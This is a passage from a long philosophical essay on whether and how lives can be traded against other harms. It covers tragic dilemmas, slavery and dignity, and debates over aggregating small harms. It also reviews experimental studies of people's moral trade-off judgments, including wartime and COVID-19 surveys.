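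One of her examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter or lose his fleet, which she discussed on television in *Martha Nussbaum: Applying the Lessons of Ancient Greece*. Suppose Agamemnon counts the people on the ships and correctly concludes that he should kill his daughter. He has answered the obvious question. In Aeschylus's play he then has her lifted over the altar like a goat, and most readers feel that something has gone badly wrong that a better calculation would not have fixed.

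Facing the tragic question also prompts people to design a society in which such choices arise less often. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, the staff may be right to give it to the patient who is more likely to recover. But if they also ask whether they have wronged the other patient, they are more likely to ask why there was only one ventilator. Nussbaum applies this to the basic entitlements that a constitution might guarantee. A citizen who goes without one has a complaint, even if the policy responsible does more good than harm.

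None of this counts against having an exchange rate, because Nussbaum accepts that calculation helps with the question it addresses. A person can also choose correctly and still regret the loss. Someone who concludes that ending slavery outweighed 750,000 deaths can mourn every one of them and doesn't have to think the deaths have been cancelled.

It is harder to say whether the right choice can also be a wrong. If every option were wrong, a person could be guilty of something they could not avoid, and many philosophers reject that possibility. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road will feel terrible for years, but has done nothing wrong. Agamemnon's case is less clear because he kills on purpose. But the tragic question is worth asking even if nobody is ever forced to do wrong, because the victims may be owed an apology or compensation, and someone may have been at fault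 earlier for letting the dilemma arise.

Even if the doctor in the hospital refuses to compare the two patients out of respect for their dignity, one of them will go without the ventilator. In *The Tragedy of Costs and Benefits*, an essay on the COVID-19 pandemic, Roberto Tallarita (2020) calls weighing costs and benefits indispensable for moral clarity but warns that it has limits. Respect for dignity can still govern how the doctor chooses. It forbids favouring the richer patient, and it may require being honest with the patient who doesn't get the ventilator.

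### Slavery and the price of a person

American slavery put literal prices on people. For a follower of Kant, this was wrong even apart from the violence, because it treated persons as things that an owner could replace. Kant himself did not apply the principle consistently. Capener (2023), in *Every Man Has His Price*, points out that in the *Doctrine of Right* of 1797, Kant speculated that the use of enslaved Black people as currency might help explain the origin of money. He thereby treated them as having a price rather than dignity, which shows that an appeal to dignity protects people only when whoever makes it counts them as persons.

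The price of a slave reflected what a buyer hoped to gain from a person, while the break-even weight, the exchange rate between slavery and death, measures what the person lost. If a year of slavery is half as bad as losing a year of life, it doesn't follow that an enslaved person is worth half as much as a free one. The same rate would apply to a senator captured by slavers. Some calculations do violate equal dignity, such as those that value soldiers' lives more highly than enslaved people's because the soldiers have higher incomes, and a believer in dignity is right to reject them.

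Even paying money for a person can serve that person's dignity. In 1846 British friends of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, raised about £150 to buy his legal freedom. Some abolitionists objected that the payment recognised a right to own him, but Douglass defended the payment. He had the better case, because refusing to pay would have left him liable to recapture to uphold a principle meant to protect him.

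When a life is weighed against money, a follower of Kant can say that dignity ranks above price. That doesn't settle the case of the Civil War, where there were persons on both sides of the trade. One could argue that dignity forbids the trade. The war killed men who had never agreed to die for anyone's freedom, and a government that drafts a man and sends him to die for strangers comes close to using him merely as a means. But one could equally argue that dignity demands the trade, because slavery used 4 million people merely as means for their whole lives. The federal government had also taken part by sending fugitives back to their owners, so it had a duty to stop as well as an opportunity to help. It could have stopped sending people back without killing anyone, but that would not have freed the people still held in Georgia.

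Kant gives some guidance about priorities by separating duties we owe to others, such as not attacking their freedom, from the meritorious duty to further their ends as far as we can. On this basis, we can condemn the slaveholder without any calculation. The distinction also limits what a rescuer may do to people who are in the way, but it doesn't settle how many deaths a rescue can justify.

Someone who refused all comparisons between persons could not appeal to numbers even to say that one more death in the war would be less bad than leaving millions of people enslaved. Most people would say that one death was worth it, and would begin to hesitate somewhere between one death and 4 million, which means they are comparing amounts.

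## Whether many lesser harms can add up to a death

Aggregation means adding up the harms or benefits of different people to compare totals. Someone who accepts one death in the war but hesitates at 4 million is aggregating deaths. The Civil War calculation aggregated twice, turning 750,000 deaths into 30 million lost years and 4 million captivities into a total of years in slavery, though no single person lost 30 million years. An objector could agree that ten years of slavery is as bad for one person as losing five years of life, but still deny that the slavery of many people ever adds up to somebody else's death.

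### Taurek's coin

Five people each need a fifth of the available drug to survive, and another person, David, needs all of it. Lawlor discusses this case, from John Taurek's 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?*, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. Most people would give the drug to the five, but Taurek would toss a coin, even if there were fifty people instead of five.

If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone, and a friend who owned it could give it to him. Taurek saw no reason why a stranger should have to choose differently. He also denied that the deaths of the five add up to a greater loss than David's, because each person loses only one life and no one suffers the combined loss.

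Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that people have a special permission to favour themselves. A man may perhaps save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but a bystander who could save either should clearly save the life. So we can't infer what a stranger should do from what David may do for himself. Parfit also thought that equal concern for each person is the reason to count how many people are saved, since five survivals matter more than one if everyone's survival matters equally.

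Suppose the six don't yet know which of them will need the whole dose. Flipping a coin would give each of them an even chance of living, while a policy of saving the five would give each five chances in six, so all six would want the rescuer to save the five. David can answer that he does know he is the one who needs the whole dose, and that nobody asked him beforehand. But if a coin landed in David's favour, each of the five could make the same objection.

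Someone can believe that numbers matter without believing that one person may be sacrificed to save more. Frances Kamm, interviewed in Voorhoeve's *Frances Kamm* (2009), would not push a bystander in front of a trolley to save five others, but she holds that a rescuer who can help either one person or five, without mistreating anybody, should help the five. Taurek's view that numbers don't count doesn't help most critics of the war, because it implies that 750,000 deaths are no worse than one.

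### The separateness of persons

A dental patient accepts the pain of the drill because she will later enjoy healthy teeth. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which judges acts by total welfare, extends this way of choosing from one person to a whole society, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. If one person suffers the pain and someone else gets the benefit, the benefit doesn't compensate the person who suffered.

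This is a good reason to treat trades between lives differently from trades within one life, but it can't rule out every trade between lives. Anyone who supports taxing rich people to feed poor ones accepts that a loss to one person can be worth a gain to another, even if the loser isn't compensated.

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example suggests a narrower limit. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and will be in severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts a football match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones however many viewers there are.

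Parfit offered another explanation, that Jones is much worse off than the viewers and benefits to worse-off people matter more. This would also explain why it is better to give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer than fifty more years to one adult. But the extra weight only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh Jones. If his hour is as bad as 10,000 spoiled matches, and we multiply that by 100 because he is worse off, then his hour counts as much as a million spoiled matches, and a World Cup final has far more than a million viewers.

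Parfit also attacked the idea that some benefits are too small to add up. One example is the principle that one more year of life for one person is better than one more minute for any number of others. If we applied this principle once for each person in a community of just over a million, everyone would gain a year. If we instead gave everyone else a minute each time, everyone would gain two years, since a year has about 525,600 minutes. Following the principle every time would therefore leave everyone worse off. A defender can say that it still holds for a single choice, and wars do not usually involve a million such choices in which the same people take turns to benefit.

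### Headaches and speed limits

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that even trivial harms can add up to outweigh a death. If we judge acts by their results, he says, it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent enough mild headaches. People who think there are rules against killing can reject that conclusion and still agree that one death would be a better outcome than that many headaches.

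Norcross's main evidence is the speed limit. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, but most people think the country has no duty to impose one. Norcross asks those who disagree the same question about a limit of 40 miles per hour, then 30, then a ban on private cars. In Ashenfelter and Greenstone's speed-limit study, drivers saved the equivalent of five minutes on each of 1.5 million journeys for every extra death.

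One difference is that nobody can name the people whom a higher speed limit kills. Norcross thinks this can't matter. He imagines a governor who learns that a few people have survived a disaster in New York and destroys the city with a hydrogen bomb before anyone can find out who they are. The governor has done no less wrong than if he had known their names. A better reply is that the drivers who run the risk also benefit from faster roads, whereas the innocent person in the headache case gets nothing.

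Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, tries to close that gap by way of risk:

1. One death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each.
2. Exposing five million people to that risk is better than letting each of them have a moderate headache for a day.
3. So one death is better than five million headaches.

Five million such risks will kill five people on average, and if the risks are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least two people will die. The first step is therefore hard to deny, although the philosopher Michael Otsuka holds that many people's small risks should not add up against one person's certain and serious harm. The second step is plausible because people take such risks to fetch painkillers. But the people who die fetching painkillers are among those who stood to gain, while the person who dies in the conclusion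 need not be. The argument works for anyone who cares only about how many people suffer each harm, but someone who also cares whether the victims stood to gain can reject it.

### Torture and dust specks

The slogan "shut up and multiply", which the LessWrong commenter used to mock the war's arithmetic, comes from a more extreme version of this dispute, about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008) defends choosing the torture. In one version, the number of people is 3^^^3, a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Yudkowsky stipulates that the specks cause no car crashes or other distant effects.

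He argues that three lives count three times as much as one, however many other people there are, and that specks add up in the same way. If each speck adds the same small amount of badness, and the torture is only a finite number of times worse than one speck, then enough specks must be worse than the torture.

Someone who prefers the specks has to deny one of those premises. If each further speck adds less, so that the total never passes a ceiling, Smith's objection applies, because the last sufferer hardly counts. If no finite number of specks is as bad as the torture, preventing torture has lexical priority, which brings back the problem with small risks. Yudkowsky admits that his own case also rests on intuitions. He trusts the intuition that more is better and distrusts people's feelings about very large numbers.

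### A chain from death to headaches

Aggregation is appealing even with smaller numbers. In the table below, each row replaces every harm in the row above with 30 somewhat milder ones.

| Harm | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 |
| Paralysis from the neck down | 30 |
| Loss of both legs | 900 |
| Loss of a foot | 27,000 |
| Broken leg | 810,000 |
| Sprained ankle | 24.3 million |
| Headache for a day | 729 million |

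Many people would say each row is worse than the one above it. It is worse for 30 people to lose both legs than for one to be paralysed, and worse for 30 people to sprain an ankle than for one to break a leg. If "worse than" is transitive, 729 million headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who thinks 30 is too few can make the same argument with a thousand.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that if no number of headaches outweighs a death, and harms form a complete and transitive ranking, then a series of gradually milder harms from death to headaches must contain a sharp break. At some step, a certain number of harms is worse than *any* number of slightly milder ones. Without such a break, enough paralysis would outweigh a death, enough lost legs would outweigh that much paralysis, and so on down to headaches.

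The break can be less drastic than it sounds. Perhaps enough broken legs could outweigh one lost foot, or even a hundred, but no number of broken legs could outweigh some larger number of lost feet, such as 27,000. Still, it is hard to say where a break could be. Norcross thinks death is the most likely place, since it takes everything a person has. But if the break is there, one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

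Another possibility is that the ranking is incomplete, so that at some steps the larger group of milder harms is neither better nor worse than the smaller group of graver ones. The chain then fails without a sharp break. Norcross makes the related point that even if it is vague where the break comes, there is still a first step that isn't definitely for the worse, which contradicts the claim that every step is. That is correct, but giving up certainty about one step in a long chain is much easier to accept than a sharp break.

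### Temkin and the denial of transitivity

Larry Temkin accepts the judgment about each step and the judgment comparing the first and last cases, and gives up transitivity. His version, developed from one by Stuart Rachels, concerns a single very long life. It starts with two years of excruciating torture. At each step the pain becomes a little milder and lasts twice as long, which seems worse. After 24 steps the person has a hangnail for more than 32 million years, and most people would prefer that to the torture.

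Norcross doubts that anyone can judge the last comparison. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes of an 80-year life, and nobody can imagine having a hangnail for millions of years. He also points out that enough minor miseries can outweigh torture in at least some cases. He compares a long, mostly happy life that includes two years of torture but is still worth living with a life of tasteless food, ill-fitting clothes, tedious work, contemptuous colleagues, a draughty room and so many similar deprivations that it is not worth living. The second life is worse, although nothing in it resembles torture.

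Temkin suggests that torture's badness might run from 0 to 10 and a hangnail's only from 0 to 1, with two years of torture at 7. A hangnail could then never reach 7, however long it lasted. But he also says that each life in the sequence is worse than the one before, so the scores must rise from 7 at every step and can't end between 0 and 1, the range for a hangnail. Temkin could drop the scores and keep his view, but the conflict shows how little of ordinary measurement is possible without transitivity.

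A circular ranking also makes choices difficult. Suppose a driver must send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, where it will kill one person, break a million legs, or cause ten billion mild headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better. Accepting that enough headaches outweigh a death at least gives the driver an answer, and so does a break or a gap in the ranking.

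### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers think that whether harms add up depends on what they are weighed against. Kamm holds that saving somebody from a sore throat is too trivial to affect a decision when other people's lives are at stake. For Scanlon, a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it, a view known as limited, or partial, aggregation.

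Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his view Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person has a stronger claim to help the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. Her claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. On this view, a rescuer should satisfy the set of relevant claims with the greatest total strength.

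*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) tests whether a lesser harm can count against a death by asking whether a person may spare himself that harm instead of saving a stranger's life. Suppose a man has resources that could either keep him from becoming paraplegic or cure a stranger's fatal illness. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but he is allowed to save his own legs. Paraplegia can therefore count against a death, and preventing enough cases of it can take priority over saving a life. He would not be allowed to let the stranger die to spare himself a headache, so headaches never count against a death, however many there are.

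In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% would save the life in both cases, and only 4.9% would let enough headaches outweigh the life. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers, but the survey shows that the view appeals to more people than the few who have defended it in print.

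Oddly, on this view, adding an option that a rescuer won't choose can change which of the other options she should choose. Suppose losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. A rescuer who can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger should save the billion. If she could instead save one person from death, the fingers would no longer count, because they are irrelevant to death, and she should save the thousand from paraplegia. So she has a reason to find out whether she could save the dying person, even though she won't save that person either way.

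Voorhoeve replies that promises work like this. Someone may decline to give his spare room to an asylum seeker because he values his privacy. If he had already promised the room to an old friend, it would be wrong to keep it empty, but he could break the promise in order to house the asylum seeker. The promise rules out keeping the room empty even if he doesn't end up giving it to his friend. This is a fair answer, and it suggests that the oddity isn't unique to aggregation.

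### A lifeboat and some hospital wards

Groups whose members face different harms cause more trouble. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) describes a lifeboat crew who can reach either 100 people facing a mild impairment or ten facing a severe one. Ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and ten severe ones outweigh a death, but mild impairments don't count when a death is at stake. An ethics adviser sends the boat to the 100. The crew then learn that a dying person has joined the 100, which they take as a further reason to keep going. The adviser tells them to turn around, because the mild impairments no longer count and the ten severe ones outweigh the one death.

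The adviser compares every claim with the strongest one in the whole situation. When the strongest is a claim against death, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. That leaves only the dying person's claim on that side, and the ten severe impairments outweigh it. By this method, adding a dying person to the group with mild impairments makes that group less worth saving.

The adviser could instead compare each claim only with those on the other side. The boat then stays on course, but Tomlin uses another case to challenge this rule. One dying person faces ten people with severe impairments, whose claims narrowly win. Then one person with a mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the other. The one person's claim counts because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment, but the billion claims don't count because the strongest claim against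 them is a death. The one added claim can therefore tip the balance toward saving the dying person. Tomlin tries further rules and doubts that any can avoid both kinds of result.

Joe Horton raised a similar problem in 2018 and called it a fatal dilemma for limited aggregation. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* restates it with hospital wards. In this version, four lost limbs are as bad as a death, four lost fingers are as bad as a case of paraplegia, and lost fingers are not relevant to deaths.

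| Choice | One side | Other side | Patients to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The limbs |
| Separate | 100 paraplegias | 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers |
| Combined | 1 death and 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | The death and paraplegias |

The two groups that lost when the wards were separate both win once the hospital merges them. Hart accepts this result and proposes a rule to explain it, setting each claim against the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the merged wards, the paraplegias cancel the lost limbs, so no relevant claim is left to weigh against the death. Hart thinks this is also more respectful, because it is better to tell someone that she must lose a limb because others would have been paralysed than because others would have lost fingers.

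Horton finds it absurd that a rescuer with two pairs of buttons should save different people depending on whether her arms are long enough to press a button in each pair at once. Hart replies that the rescuer faces two independent choices however long her arms are. Merging the wards is different because saving one group then rules out saving another. This answers the objection about arm length, but the hospital's priorities still depend on how administrators group patients.

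Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from cases of risk that no limited aggregation view is adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same problem arises without risk when someone makes several decisions in a row. Wu argues that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about choices over time, and rejects those principles. Parfit's example of years and minutes illustrates this kind of conflict, since a choice that seems right each time can leave everyone worse off in the end.

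More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé (2025), in *Partial Aggregation*, a workshop outline, still list as an open question whether the view is consistent or collapses into either full aggregation or scepticism about adding at all. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) looks for rankings of whole societies that satisfy both a non-aggregation principle and an aggregation principle. Under the first, roughly, for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people could bear without making things worse. Under the second, a small sacrifice by one person is acceptable if enough others gain enough. The two are compatible because the aggregation principle doesn't imply that enough slightly milder harms always outweigh a graver one, which is the claim that the chain from death to headaches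 depends on.

### Slavery is not a headache

To apply Voorhoeve's test to slavery, suppose slavers are coming for a woman who has a boat. She can escape in it or lend it to a stranger who will die unless they reach a doctor. If lending it would mean 20 years in slavery, hardly anyone would say she must do so. Her claim is therefore relevant to a death, and enough claims like hers can outweigh a death. The answer is probably the same for one year of slavery, though less clearly. If she faced only a day of forced labour, most people would say she should lend the boat.

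The people the Civil War freed would otherwise have faced many more years of slavery, perhaps for the rest of their lives. On a limited view, their claims add up in the ordinary way, so the total favours the war if each claim against slavery was more than 18.75% (again the commenter's figure) as strong as a claim against death. A person can accept this calculation and still refuse to trade a life for any number of headaches.

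The limit means that multiplying people by years is safe only when each person's share of the harm is grave. Ten more years of slavery for 4 million people is 40 million years. Spread over 8 billion people, the same total would be less than two days each. Someone who only adds up years has to treat the two as equally bad, but under the limit, two days of forced labour might not count against even one death, however many people had to do it. The limit also excludes the war's minor costs, so no number of Northerners paying slightly higher taxes could count against freeing someone from decades of slavery.

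The 31.2% who would let no amount of paraplegia outweigh a death would presumably let no amount of slavery outweigh one either. Their position is consistent, but they would have to leave 4 million people enslaved to save one soldier, which is much harsher than refusing to let headaches outweigh a death.

Limited aggregation is mostly a view about whom to rescue. Tomlin points out that a duty to save the many doesn't imply that we may kill the one to save them. So someone who weighs the combined claims of enslaved people against the claims of people killed in a war to free them still needs a separate argument for fighting the war.

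## What experiments show about intuitions on such trades

The arguments about lifeboats, blockades and headaches all appeal to intuitions, mostly those of philosophers. Psychologists and economists have studied how other people judge trades that involve lives. Those judgments imply an exchange rate only if people agree to compare the two goods, change their answers when the amounts change, and avoid contradicting themselves. Most people fail one of these conditions in some experiments but do surprisingly well in others.

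### The hospital administrator

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, told 228 people a story about Robert, who manages care at a large hospital. In one version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or keep the money for better equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. This is a taboo trade-off, an exchange of something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In the other version, Robert must choose which of two dying boys gets the only available liver. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off because both options involve something sacred.

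The story also said what Robert chose and whether he found the decision easy or agonized over it. Participants rated him on several scales, which the researchers combined into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

| What Robert did | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Spent the $1 million on Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the $1 million for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Gave the only liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
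| Gave the only liver to the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People were angriest with Robert when he thought hard and then kept the money. Even when he saved Johnny, thinking hard more than doubled the outrage. When he had to choose which of two boys would get the one liver, people judged him more favourably if he thought hard, whichever boy he chose. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that people object to the very act of comparing money with a life. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, similarly hold that people asked what their children are worth in money find the question offensive as well as confusing.

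The participants could evidently rank a child's life against $1 million, since they did so at once and blamed Robert for needing time to do the same. The story also leaves out what the money would do. Equipment and good doctors save patients too, and if the story had named a child whom the new equipment would save, the choice would have looked much more like the one between the two boys. Tetlock had earlier found that people become less opposed to organ sales when they are persuaded that the sales would save lives and that desperation would not drive poor people to sell.

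What counts as taboo also varies with politics and over time. In a companion experiment with student activists, the sale of organs, votes and adoption rights outraged socialists, liberals and conservatives, but hardly bothered libertarians. The list of taboo sales also included paying somebody to do one's military service. Americans did this openly during the Civil War, but it had become unacceptable by the First World War.

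The Civil War set lives against freedom, and most people hold both sacred. A LessWrong commenter called it perverse even to hesitate over that trade, although one would expect people to respect somebody who agonized over it. Tetlock's participants felt much the same about Robert when he hesitated over Johnny.

### Protected values

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) define protected values as those that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. They propose that these values come from rules about what a person may do, rather than from a view about which outcomes are worst.

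This would explain some otherwise odd findings summarized in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000). People with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect the company or anyone else's behaviour. They often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They are also less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several.

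Suppose a vaccine would prevent 1,000 children from dying in an epidemic but would itself kill some children. Anyone who cared only about the number of deaths would approve it as long as it killed fewer than 1,000. Baron and Leshner gave 63 people eight dilemmas of this kind, about children, refugees, species and forests. On average, participants were willing to cause at most about half as much harm as they would prevent, and people with more protected values set lower limits.

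When people say that nothing could justify a death, their answer counts against an exchange rate only if it is about outcomes. If Baron and Spranca are right about where protected values come from, many of these people are stating a rule against killing, and may still have a view about how many years of slavery would be as bad as a death.

### Ignoring the numbers

Insensitivity to the number of lives at stake is harder to defend. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked students how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. So the students would pay about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second, although a life saved is the same good in both. The researchers suggested that each additional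 life seems to matter less when many are at stake. Later attempts to replicate their findings have had mixed results.

Willingness to pay can be even less sensitive to quantity. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than 0.05 cents in the last. Some estimates of the value of a statistical life come from surveys with the same problem.

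*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997), a review of such studies, suggests that people often report how important a kind of good is and disregard how much of it is on offer. Their answers also vary with things that ought to be irrelevant, such as the cost of providing the good. If we divide such an answer by the number of birds or people to get a value for each, the result depends mainly on the number the researcher mentioned.

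Earlier studies found that people with protected values, which they won't trade at all, pay even less attention to quantity than others do. This might be expected, since someone who won't trade has no reason to attend to amounts, but the result seems to be partly a product of how the question was asked. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, asked in two ways, and people with protected values paid less attention to quantity than others did when asked one way and more when asked the other.

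### When absolute refusals give way

Baron and Leshner ran seven small experiments to test whether people who call a value absolute mean it. Each had about 50 participants, most of them students. In the first, the researchers read out 13 actions, such as electing a politician who has made racist comments or taking dying patients' organs without consent. In 57% of answers, participants said no benefit could ever make the action acceptable.

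In the experiment that included the vaccine, the researchers then asked participants to think of a benefit great enough to justify some of the actions they had judged. The share of absolute answers about those actions fell from 48% to 34%, but it stayed at about 46% for actions participants had not been asked to reconsider. So finding an exception to one rule did not prompt people to look for exceptions to the others.

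Small risks had a larger effect. Forty-nine people took the role of an official deciding whether to allow a new kind of wheat. The wheat might, for instance, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but it might also cause a fatal allergic reaction in one of every million people who ate it, or make a wild plant extinct. Some participants said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm at all. Even so, when the benefit was certain, they approved it in 43% of cases if the chance of the harm was 1 in 10 million, and in 7.5% if it was 1 in 10. Where participants had no such absolute objection, approval fell from 86% to 34% over the same range.

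The 43% may have been treating a 1 in 10 million chance as zero, as a defender of lexical priority could advise. Baron and Leshner therefore also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. The harms included refusing life-saving surgery to someone who couldn't pay. If no benefit can outweigh even one occurrence, one should be as unacceptable as 125, but people were more willing to accept one. The amount affected their judgments about protected values about as much as it affected their other judgments.

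Another experiment set protected values against each other. Fifty-two people imagined being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights. In about two thirds of the cases where both programmes were protected, participants did not think it would be wrong to cut either. In 23%, they said that such choices can always be avoided. Some apparently absolute values may therefore rest on a factual belief that nobody will ever have to choose between them.

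Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That fits many but not all of their participants. In one experiment, people could say that exceptions were imaginable but never happened, or that they happened but were too hard to recognize. Even with these options, in 38% of their answers they said they could imagine no situation in which the action would be acceptable. The order of the questions also mattered in the experiment on amounts. People accepted the risky options in 36% of cases if they rated the risks first, but in only 18% if they had first said which values were absolute. Some seem to have tried to be consistent with what they had just said.

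### A test of consistency

People who are willing to trade might still do it haphazardly. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,745 American adults recruited online. Participants read that country A was certain to win a war against country B. A could keep fighting with conventional weapons, which would kill millions of soldiers, or bomb civilians to make B surrender sooner, or do some of each. Participants said what felt morally right in 21 scenarios, which differed in how many soldiers were at risk and how many would be saved for each civilian killed.

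The researchers then applied a test from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. It works by looking for choices that no single ranking could explain. Suppose somebody made these two choices:

| Scenario | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | Spare 2 million civilians, save no soldiers | Spare no civilians, save 6 million soldiers |
| Second | Spare no civilians, save 4 million soldiers | Spare 2 million civilians, save 1 million soldiers |

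The first choice implies that sparing 2 million civilians is at least as good as saving 6 million soldiers, so it must be better than saving 4 million. The second implies that saving 4 million soldiers is at least as good as both sparing 2 million civilians and saving 1 million soldiers, so it must be better than sparing the civilians alone. These conclusions contradict each other. The test counts such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of several choices.

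A participant could violate consistency up to 152 times over the 21 scenarios. Simulated people who answered at random typically did so 61 times. In the basic version, where the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war, 71% of the real participants committed no violations, and 94% committed seven or fewer. Each participant also answered a second set, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Of those told that the civilians had supported the war, 77% made consistent choices throughout, as did 78% of those told that the soldiers had volunteered.

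Most people also compromised. In at least one of their two sets, 71% chose to sacrifice some civilians but fewer than would have saved the most lives. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers in the basic version. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, the formula is approximately

rightness = √(0.61 × c) + √(0.39 × s)

The number of soldiers' lives that people weigh equally against one civilian's depends on how many of each a plan saves. When a plan saves as many civilians as soldiers, one more civilian counts for about 1.25 more soldiers. When it saves four times as many soldiers as civilians, one more civilian counts for about 2.5. The 1.25 figure rises to about 2.1 if the soldiers volunteered, and falls to about 1 if the civilians supported the war. So people put a higher value on the lives of those who had not agreed to the war.

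However, a person can pass the test without having an exchange rate. Someone who always spares every civilian gives civilians lexical priority and still passes perfectly. About a fifth of the participants chose the same extreme every time. Consistent choices also aren't necessarily decent, since a person who gave no weight to one side's dead would pass too.

The study is part of a dispute with the psychologist Joshua Greene, who has argued that the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm, while a separate reasoning process counts the lives. If the alarm can't be weighed against other considerations, people should go to one extreme or the other rather than compromising. Greene responded that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answer that he misses their main point, that the compromises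 were consistent with each other. They say no version of his theory explains this consistency.

Guzmán and colleagues go too far when they also say that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, and that nobody could keep track of so many choices by conscious reasoning. A person who always picked the plan halfway between the extremes would pass a test of consistency, apart from rounding, because those choices maximize the number of civilians saved multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. She would not need to remember her earlier answers or have a view about what a civilian is worth. Not everyone can have used that rule, since participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them. But some of the consistency may come from simple rules like this one.

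### Pandemic deaths against schooling and income

The war study weighs lives against lives. Researchers in the Netherlands asked about lives and other goods during a real emergency. On 22 April 2020, the morning after the prime minister had spoken on television of "diabolic dilemmas", Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, surveyed 1,009 Dutch adults. Each made nine choices between two ways of ending the lockdown, which differed in deaths, injuries, mental illness, schooling, lost income, taxes and pressure on hospitals. The researchers worked out from these choices how much of each harm the average person would accept to avoid one death:

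- 10 lasting physical injuries
- 15 lasting mental injuries
- 18 children with a lasting educational disadvantage
- 77 households losing over 15% of their income for more than three years

The answers about taxes imply that Dutch households together would pay about €2.3 million to avoid a death. This figure is believable, since the Dutch road authority uses €2.6 million. But respondents differed a great deal. In a model that sorted them into three groups, one group, about a fifth of the sample, cared a lot about taxes and gave deaths a weight that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In that model, the number of households averaged about 100 instead of 77, and ranged from 75 (highly educated women aged 66 to 74) to 131 (young men with little education).

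Chorus and colleagues also looked for aversion to taboo trade-offs. They tested whether people disliked a plan combining more deaths with lower taxes more than their separate dislike of deaths and taxes would predict. Three quarters of the sample seemed to, 21% strongly and 54% moderately. The remaining quarter seemed to like the combination, which is hard to believe because, in the same model, this group gave by far the most weight to avoiding deaths. The researchers warn that their data could barely separate the aversion from the direct effects of deaths and taxes. When they simplified the model to avoid this problem, only about 10% of the sample showed the aversion.

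A Portuguese survey, *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), found a similar willingness to trade. Its 2,191 responses suggest that people would give up 30% of their income instead of 10% to avoid about 47 deaths a day. They would accept 45% of the population being at risk of poverty, instead of 25%, to avoid about 101 deaths a day.

Both surveys show that people will choose when they have to. The Dutch respondents had to pick one of two plans, and even the mildest plans involved at least 8,000 deaths. A respondent who thought that no government may trade lives for lower taxes could express this only by choosing the plan with fewer deaths. The statistical model would then treat that choice as putting a high price on a life.

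### Error or moral judgment?

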